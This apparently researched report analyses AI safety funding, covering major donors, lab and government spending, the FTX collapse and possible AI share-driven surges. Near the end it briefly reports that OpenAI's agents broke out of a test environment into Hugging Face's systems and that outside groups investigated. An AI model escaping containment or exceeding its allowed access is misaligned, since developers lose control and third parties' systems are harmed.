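| 2025 | about $566m | grants by the main AI safety funders |
| 2026 | about $1,852m | what those funders expect to give |

The $9 million estimate cannot include Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which was worth $10 million a year. Leaving it out is defensible because OpenAI mostly did capability research, but including it would have more than doubled the total.

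The figures for 2019 and 2024 imply that funding grew about 23% a year. That is fast for a charitable cause, but the cost of training the most expensive AI models was growing 2.4-fold a year. The table omits 2022, when Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was briefly a large donor.

### One funder, three totals for 2024

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money still comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. But the $111 million count for 2024 includes only $63.6 million from Coefficient Giving.

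Most of the gap probably comes from a difference in scope. The count covers research on risks from advanced AI, while Coefficient's figure also includes security and field-building, such as training courses, events and help for people changing careers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a third total, for its technical AI safety team alone, of $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. That team's share of the money therefore rose from 27% to 45%.

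Grants missing from Coefficient's public database, which the count relied on, explain some of the rest. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for AI safety projects, notes that the database shows $324.3 million for Coefficient's whole AI fund in 2025, less than the $351 million Coefficient says it committed. If a similar share was missing in 2024, that would account for only about $13 million of the $104 million gap.

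Safety funding probably about doubled in 2025. The totals of $111 million for 2024 and $566 million for 2025 imply a fivefold rise, but using Coefficient's own figure in both years gives about $216 million and $508 million, a rise of 2.4 times. The 2024 count also leaves out several donors on the 2025 list, so the actual rise was probably somewhat smaller.

Coefficient's totals are commitments, some of which will take years to pay out. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It is giving Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Those two grants add $138 million to the 2026 total but will pay out about $58 million a year.

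### Thirteen funders and a few fortunes

Manifund lists 13 funders and gives its best guess at what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to rich donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
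| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Four smaller funders | about $7m | $33m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

Coefficient's share of AI safety funding was 72% in 2025, or 69% using its own figure of $351 million, and Manifund's numbers imply 54% for 2026. The apparent fall depends largely on guesses about 2026 giving by Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. Longview has taken down the hiring page that gave its $200 million target, and the OpenAI Foundation hasn't published its safety grants. If Longview only repeated its 2025 giving and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing, Coefficient's share would be 68%, almost the same as in 2025.

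Some money appears twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants of its own, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The overlap is small, since removing BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund from the 2026 list would lower the total by $23 million, or just over 1%. The list also has gaps. Astralis raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, but has no entry for 2025.

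The field is less varied than the number of organisations suggests, because the same people back several of them. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, has supplied most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him, and the two agreed to supply $34.1 million and $29.0 million to that year's main round. Both also back Lightcone Commons, which pools donors' money and has part-time evaluators recommend grants. Macroscopic, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research, was, like Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

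### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is far wealthier than any other safety funder but has given little to safety so far. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion and announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", with no deadline. The foundation's tax filing puts its assets at $167 billion at the end of that year, more than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

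OpenAI's non-profit made only $7.6 million of grants in 2024, according to its tax return. The total rose to about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of it for community groups. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) mentions job training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion over the next year for medical research and work on the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and children's mental health (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). Three months later Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety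 of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of it is safety funding in the sense of reducing severe risks. Model safety certainly qualifies, since OpenAI describes it as independent testing, industry standards and research into preventing or detecting problems. Defences against AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks probably do too, but studies of how children use chatbots do not.

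By 1 November the foundation had still not listed these grants, so Manifund's figure of $250 million is an estimate, and it is nearly twice the only public number. A month later the foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments across all its programmes in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology news site TMTPost (*OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, 2026).

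Even $250 million is only 0.15% of the foundation's assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be about $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. It also can't easily spend its wealth, because its endowment is a hard-to-sell stake in one company, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Much of the money hoped for from other donors depends on AI company shares, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

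### What labs spend on their own safety work

Labs employ many safety researchers, but outsiders have to estimate the cost. The usual method is to estimate how many people work on safety, multiply by a typical salary, and double the result to cover taxes, offices and equipment. One estimate for 2023 assumed that Anthropic had 10 to 40 safety researchers and that OpenAI and DeepMind had 5 to 20 each. Including Conjecture, a small London lab, the total was about $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million.

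Doubling the salary is a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two safety non-profits, whose total costs were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. Neither trained leading models. A lab that runs experiments on such models probably spends far more on computing, so doubling salaries is likely to underestimate its costs.

The uncertainty is much larger in 2026. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September. If a tenth of them worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year, they would cost $530 million, nearly as much as all 13 outside funders gave in 2025. If 1% of the $70 billion of computing that Anthropic has to buy within 12 months went to safety experiments, that would add $700 million. Without knowing those two shares, an outsider can't tell whether a lab spends $200 million or $2 billion.

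Labs' public promises are not a reliable substitute. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI smarter than people. Fortune reported the following May that the team never got close to that amount.

It is also hard to say which work counts as safety work. OpenAI's researchers helped develop a method for training a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly as safety research. The same method made ChatGPT pleasant to use, so an accountant could reasonably put its cost under either safety or product development.

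The money labs give to outside researchers is easier to count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced a joint AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in October 2023. Philanthropists, including Tallinn, supplied part of it. In the same month, Google promised to invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic alone. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals share more than $5 million, and the remaining money will go to narrow, urgent projects. The fund appears to be winding down.

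### Governments

Britain made the first large public commitment in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when its government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a taskforce on AI models like the one behind ChatGPT. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. The sum was larger than the $111 million total counted for 2024, but the government did not make clear how many years the money had to cover.

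The British institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, or roughly $90 million. Congress set aside up to $10 million in the 2024 budget for its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both spend much of their money on their own staff and on testing models, so only a fraction is available for grants to independent researchers.

Public and private funding is also hard to add up because some programs combine the two. America's National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. The British institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside research, has Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities among its backers. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing that it valued at $250 million over five years. This is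 worth up to $50 million a year to teams that need chips, but they can't use it for salaries.

DARPA, the American defence agency that cut AI projects in the 1970s, now runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation. The programme offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

### About 400 dollars to one

The 13 outside funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. The five biggest spenders on data centres will probably have capital expenditure of $755 billion that year, which is 408 times as much, down from 673 times in 2025. Outside safety funding would therefore more than triple while the five companies' capital expenditure doubled, but safety funding started from a very low base and its total includes grants that will be paid over several years.

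The ratio is a fairly good measure of how little money independent researchers have compared with the companies whose systems they study, but a worse measure of how much effort goes into safety. Much of the $755 billion pays for machines that will answer customers' questions or run ordinary cloud services, and the $1.85 billion leaves out labs' own safety teams and the government institutes. If the labs spent $2 billion on safety and governments $200 million, including that money would lower the ratio to about 190.

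Research budgets make a fairer comparison. Outside safety grants in 2024 totaled between $111 million and $216 million, depending on which grants are counted. OpenAI's research computing that year cost roughly $5 billion, or 23 to 45 times as much.

None of these ratios shows how much safety funding would be enough. Researchers can study a model that somebody else paid to train, so a dollar may achieve more in safety work than in building the model. But that advantage is shrinking. Coefficient now encourages its strongest grantees to request more money for computing and for the higher salaries needed to compete for staff.

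### Why safety money has different drivers

A safety group usually has nothing to sell. Suppose a $10 million research project would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit to the world is $1 billion, a hundred times the cost. A company that would bear 1% of the damage gains only $10 million, so it breaks even and has good reason to hope somebody else will pay. An outside investor gains almost nothing, because she can't charge the people the research protects.

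AI safety funders usually don't make money by selling shares either. Coefficient sometimes buys shares in AI safety and biosecurity companies, but by default it donates them to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it pays people to study.

Competition could keep AI companies spending on capabilities through a bad year, but it has little effect on safety donors. Microsoft had reason to invest more when Google pulled ahead, while a donor who learns that someone else will pay for a project can spend her money elsewhere. Safety groups do compete with labs for researchers, which raises the cost of safety work without bringing in money for it. Some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies.

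Total funding for AI safety depends mostly on a few donors and on when they think powerful AI will arrive. Suppose a donor has $10 billion and wants to spend all of it before powerful AI arrives. Ignoring investment returns, she can give $500 million a year if she expects it in 20 years. If she changes her estimate to five years, she would have to give $2 billion a year, even though her wealth and her concern about the danger haven't changed.

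In his March 2026 letter, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that each year he had half expected AI progress to slow down, and that people who expected general AI soon had predicted better than he had. He admitted in a footnote that this kind of extrapolation can drive bubbles. He also warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because helping to create new organisations takes a lot of staff time, but six months later that giving was on track to nearly triple.

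The head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grants gave her reasons that September: rapid progress in AI, software that writes code by itself, her own daily use of AI, and the labs' unprecedented revenue growth. Demonstrations and sales can therefore attract safety donors as well as investors, because donors see them as evidence that time is short.

Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive sooner don't explain all of the increase. Coefficient is also giving much more in 2026 to global health and farm animal welfare, which those forecasts don't make more urgent. It says it is expanding every area partly to prepare for a possible wave of new donors, since organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well. Good Ventures was also eager to give faster.

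In the early years, money constrained Coefficient less than a shortage of skilled people and the lack of a clear idea of what they should do. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first official MATS group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, but the programme now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. By early 2025 better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, and Coefficient's technical team concluded that the field mainly lacked funding and talent. It made more than 200 grants that year. By September 2026 the main limit on Coefficient's own giving was its staff's time, and it had shortened its approval process enough that one $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation.

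## How fast safety funding could contract or surge

Safety funding has shrunk sharply only once. On 11 November 2022 FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy, and its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed too. The fund had opened that February and by August had given about $32 million to AI safety, including $5 million to Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant from language models, and $1.5 million for theoretical research at Cornell University. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest regular donor, gave about $46 million in all of 2023.

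### What FTX's grantees did

The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing and warned that they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had promised. Grantees also had to return many of the payments they had received after about 11 August, because a bankrupt company's creditors can pursue money it paid out shortly before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, a small safety research group, said it would give back a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money rightly belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

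Many grantees turned to other donors. Some people had left their jobs to start safety projects while the fund was open, so more people were now competing for roughly as much money as before it opened. In the summer of 2023 Lightspeed Grants, a new fund with about $5 million to give, received about 600 applications. That September the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, said it would be short by about $450,000 a month, almost as much as it normally gave.

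Other donors replaced part of the loss fairly quickly. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $18 million in 2022 and $33 million in 2023, an increase that covered nearly half of what FTX had given to AI safety. Even so, one projection in July 2023 was that the main donors would give about 30% less to AI safety that year than in 2022, though it probably undercounted Open Philanthropy. The shortage lasted through most of 2023. Before the bankruptcy, people in the field had expected FTX to give hundreds of millions of dollars a year across all the causes it supported, and AI safety grants did not reach that scale until 2025.

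### Ransohoff's 370 billion dollars

The FTX money depended on one man's fortune in one volatile industry, and the next large sums for safety depend heavily on the shares of two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, put the OpenAI Foundation's holdings and the likely giving of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion in total. The foundation's 26% of OpenAI was worth about $220 billion in May, which leaves roughly $150 billion for the Anthropic group. If these donors gave away 10% of the total each year, they would give about $37 billion a year to all causes, not just AI safety.

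The 10% is the weakest number. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that in two earlier waves of great fortunes, the wealthy gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year, despite very public efforts to persuade them to give more. That comparison is a little unfair to Ransohoff, because the earlier rate applies to total wealth, while much of the $370 billion already belongs to a foundation or has been pledged. The legal minimum payout for private foundations, 5% a year, is a reasonable middle case.

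| Share paid out each year | Giving with $370bn of assets | Giving with share prices halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ransohoff) | $37bn | $18.5bn |
| 5% (private foundations' minimum) | $18.5bn | $9.3bn |
| 1.5% (earlier fortunes) | $5.6bn | $2.8bn |

Giving would halve if share prices halved, but it could fall by 85% without any crash if donors gave slowly. If a tenth of the money went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.7 billion a year at the highest figure in the table and $280 million at the lowest. The higher amount is twice what the 13 main safety funders expect to give in 2026.

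Share prices rose after Ransohoff wrote. Forbes has estimated that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns just over 1.8% of the company, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of the November listing, those pledges are worth about $150 billion, as much as Ransohoff counted for founders and employees together. New shares issued since the Forbes estimate will have reduced the founders' percentages somewhat, and the pledges do not appear to be legally binding.

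### Waiting to sell

Founders and employees usually agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling their shares for about six months after a listing so that many sales at once don't push down the price. In July The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reported that the company was considering a different arrangement, which it may have adopted. If it used an ordinary 180-day lock-up instead, the first big sales could come on about 18 May 2027.

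That date substantially changes Ransohoff's calculation for 2027. At a 10% payout, the Anthropic group would give $15 billion in a full year but only about $9.3 billion from mid-May to December. OpenAI hasn't listed, and if its foundation can't sell a significant number of shares before 2028, total giving in 2027 would be $9.3 billion instead of $37 billion. If share prices also halved, it would be $4.7 billion. A tenth of that for safety would be $470 million, about a quarter of the 2026 total.

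Delay can shrink donations as well as postpone them, because share prices may fall. SpaceX listed in June at $135 a share and closed at $118.24 on 23 July, 12% lower. Optimism about share prices can also delay giving. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March that many Anthropic employees thought the company was undervalued, and that buyers were struggling to find any willing to sell. An employee who expects her shares to double has a good reason to wait, even if she intends to give them all away.

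Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits 5% of the company's own shares to a fund the company will own, subject to shareholders' approval, and lets the board add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the fund would start with $75 billion. If the company's value then rose by half, the fund could hold 7% of $2.25 trillion, or $158 billion. If the value instead halved, the fund would fall to $37.5 billion.

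Little of this money may go to safety research, since Anthropic does that research in-house and its example of a problem the fund might address is job losses. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has decided how its plans will work or who will choose the beneficiaries.

### If AI shares crashed

If AI shares halved in 2027, labs would cut staff and experiments because they can't easily escape their computing contracts. Safety researchers would be vulnerable because they bring in little revenue. One who lost her job might apply to an independent group whose main donor had just lost half of his fortune. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that the budget for checking AI would shrink just as the case for checking it became stronger.

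The part about donors is simple arithmetic, but the part about labs is a plausible guess. In 2024, when money was plentiful, OpenAI disbanded the team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing. A lab might therefore cut safety work for reasons other than a shortage of cash, and this case doesn't show what a lab short of cash would do.

Multi-year grants offer some protection, since an organisation with three years' money can keep its staff through a one-year market slump. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. But such grants protect only the groups that already have them, and only if the donor can pay, which FTX could not. An AI bust would harm grantees less than FTX's collapse did in one respect because, as one of Transformer's interviewees pointed out, creditors could not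 claw back gifts of honestly earned shares.

Coefficient's record in 2022 is encouraging. Moskovitz's fortune came largely from Facebook, and shares in its parent company, Meta, slumped that year. Yet Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, planned to raise its total giving from $650 million in 2022 to $700 million in 2023, which it could do because that was only about 6% of a fortune estimated at over $12 billion. It did become more selective about projects, and some grantees lost funding. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, expected its funding from Open Philanthropy to fall from $251 million in 2023 to $71 million in 2025.

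A donor who gives faster has less room to do this. If she gives 5% of her wealth a year and her wealth halves, she can keep giving the same amount for ten years before it runs out, ignoring investment returns. If she had been giving 10%, she could do so for five. Moskovitz's wife, Cari Tuna, told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that the couple were approaching a spend-down rate, a pace at which they would eventually give everything away. They have also made large promises elsewhere. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient's commitments to global health through GiveWell at $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028. If the fortune shrank, new AI safety grants would have to come out of whatever was left after those promises.

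Donors could also sell AI shares now and hold cash or unrelated assets. Some deliberately keep their shares because they expect them to soar if AI advances quickly and safety work becomes urgent, and to lose value if progress stalls and the money is needed less. This works when share prices follow AI progress. In October 2026, AI shares fell over concerns about debt and revenue while the models kept improving, so a donor relying on this strategy would have become poorer even though the danger had not decreased.

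A crash would also make some safety work cheaper. Suppose a group spends $6 million a year on staff and $4 million on computing. If the price of computing halved, the group could do the same work for $8 million, so it could absorb a 20% cut in its grant. Researchers would be easier to hire if labs were laying them off.

### Would a crash help regulation?

Some campaigners think a crash would do more for safety than any grant. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an essay written when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, argues that labs short of money would struggle to fight off restrictions, and that journalists and the public would turn against them. It urges people worried about AI to build alliances before a crash with groups such as artists, privacy campaigners and religious communities.

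Readers of the essay replied that labs probably wouldn't all fail at once, that a large company would buy any that failed, and that people would keep using AI. The essay concedes that after a crash the public would mock warnings about powerful AI. Others in the field fear the same thing, because people who had warned of fast progress would look as if they had fallen for a bubble.

A crash could plausibly make it easier to pass rules on debt, consumer protection or data centres, but harder to pass rules against extreme risks. Politics can also lower share prices, as in 2026, when fear of a regulatory crackdown after the American midterm elections helped push AI shares down.

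### What set off the surges

ChatGPT and its successor models made AI risk a mainstream subject in 2023, and governments and labs committed new money within months. Britain promised £100 million that April, and in December OpenAI announced $10 million in quick grants for outside safety research. Philanthropists responded more slowly, partly because FTX's collapse had just removed a large donor and partly because Open Philanthropy was short of staff, with only one grant-maker working mainly on technical AI safety in September 2023.

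By 2026 the largest donors had concluded from AI's progress and the labs' sales that time was short, and they had more staff and simpler procedures. Smaller funds scaled up faster than they had planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million, according to Manifund. Lightcone Commons, a pooled fund announced only in July, expected its first round to be $15 million to $25 million, and it came to about $45 million.

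Coefficient is growing partly to prepare for new donors, so they are adding to the surge before they have given much. If organisations hire in expectation of donations that arrive late or are smaller than expected, they could end up with more staff than the field can pay, as FTX's grantees did in 2023.

### Why money can outrun its use

Someone has to read each proposal, check the people behind it and decide whether to fund it. One estimate from the spring of 2026 put the number of people doing this seriously for AI safety at 30 to 60. Coefficient expected a new AI grant-maker to move more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If an extra $3.7 billion a year arrived, the field would need about 120 more grant-makers moving $30 million each, at least twice as many as it had, or 37 moving $100 million each.

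Coefficient's technical safety team tripled its staff in about a year, and its grants grew almost in proportion. One of Coefficient's grant-makers judged that the benefit per dollar stayed about the same, which implies that good projects had been waiting for someone to assess them. But that judgement came from inside the organisation, and nobody can yet measure how much any of the grants reduced the risk.

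Critics inside the field doubt that the bottleneck is real. They can name several well-regarded safety groups that could each use another $10 million, and they ask why Coefficient doesn't send it. A senior grant-maker there answered that some groups want a wider range of donors, some would spend extra money on less valuable work, and some are waiting in the queue. He added that the most time-consuming job is noticing that an organisation ought to exist and persuading somebody to found it, rather than judging applications.

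The Survival and Flourishing Fund's experience shows that a faster method can cause problems. It relies on part-time evaluators, 12 of them in 2026. Its organisers admitted that the 2026 process caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications evaluators wanted to fund did not advance. The fund later withdrew a grant because of the recipient's public statements.

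Founders are scarce too. The number of full-time technical safety researchers grew from roughly 20 at the end of 2016 to roughly 300 in September 2022, doubling about every 18 months, but the main funders' giving is set to more than triple in 2026 alone. Coefficient has responded with Project Tailwind, a call for people to start new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 for an idea to more than $200 million for a group ready to grow. It hopes to recruit many of these founders from the labs. Until they appear, part of the extra money will go to higher pay for people already in the field.

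Hughes-Smith (2026), *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, a response to Ransohoff, calls this the absorption problem and reports that the head of the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly fears a surge of money could overwhelm organisations. Even in a surge, campaigners for stricter laws could stay short of money while research groups had plenty, because American private foundations can't pay for election campaigns and face tight limits on lobbying, and Anthropic's fund rules out both.

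### Who pays the people who check the labs

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI for six days alongside two METR researchers. Redwood depends on donations, including a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient.

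Coefficient's money has come mostly from Facebook shares, but the next donors' money will come largely from the labs that groups like Redwood examine. This can affect which research gets funded even if nobody orders a grantee to be gentle. If donors who work at Anthropic tend to like research that Anthropic can use, groups that do such research will grow, and groups that want to halt Anthropic's work will not. Drug companies' funding of medical research raises the same worry, even when the researchers are honest.

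Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, argues that philanthropy has a role because governments move slowly and labs shouldn't regulate themselves. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he says, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." But Semafor also calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money.

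Coefficient tried to remove one conflict of interest in October 2026, when it announced its policy of giving away the shares it buys in AI safety and biosecurity companies. The shares go immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, so neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures profits from them. The foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) warns that the gift won't produce cash for some time. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of such investments by the end of 2027.

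The policy covers shares that Coefficient buys from now on, not those owned by other donors, including Anthropic staff who may one day give through Coefficient. Coefficient Giving's separate *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers employees' own ties and acknowledges that many employees are close to organisations that benefit from its grants. Coefficient may also keep a small indirect interest in the shares, because it already supports the malaria charity and could give it less of its own money if the shares do well.

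Astralis, a European funder, accepts no money from the major AI companies or their employees. It planned to raise about $100 million in 2026, roughly 5% of what the main safety funders expected to give. Government institutes are also independent of the labs' share prices, but they depend on politicians.

### Safety money and capability money compared

The times below are rough judgements from what each source of money did between 2022 and 2026.

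| Source | Pays for | Time to fall sharply | Time to rise sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, through Coefficient | safety | one to three years, as grants expire | about a year |
| Holders of Anthropic shares | safety and other causes | days for their wealth, months for their gifts | from about mid-2027, after a standard lock-up |
| OpenAI Foundation | safety and other causes | months for new grants | a year or more, because its shares are hard to sell |
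| Small pooled funds | safety | one funding round, or a few months | one funding round |
| Governments | safety | usually a yearly budget | months for a promise, longer for staff |
| Labs' own safety teams | safety | weeks, if managers decide | months, to hire |
| Investors in private rounds | capability | weeks | weeks |
| Hyperscalers' profits | capability | quarters | a year or more, to build |
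| Signed computing contracts | capability | years | months to sign, years to deliver |

Safety funding could contract faster than AI investment, mainly because it has almost nothing like the contracts in the last row. Anthropic alone has promised suppliers $895.4 billion, while Coefficient's largest safety grant is $160 million. After a crash, safety groups on one-year grants would be laying off staff while builders were still finishing data centres that labs had ordered years earlier. FTX's grantees lost their funding in days, whereas telecoms companies took three years to halve their capital expenditure after 2000.

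When funding surges, safety money takes longer to spend than capability money. A company with $10 billion can order chips the same day, but a safety donor with that much must first find people to do the work.

Safety funding is also small enough that one person could transform it. At the listing price, one Anthropic co-founder's pledge was worth about $21.6 billion. If that founder gave a tenth of it to AI safety in one year, the gift would be larger than the total the 13 main funders expect to give in 2026.
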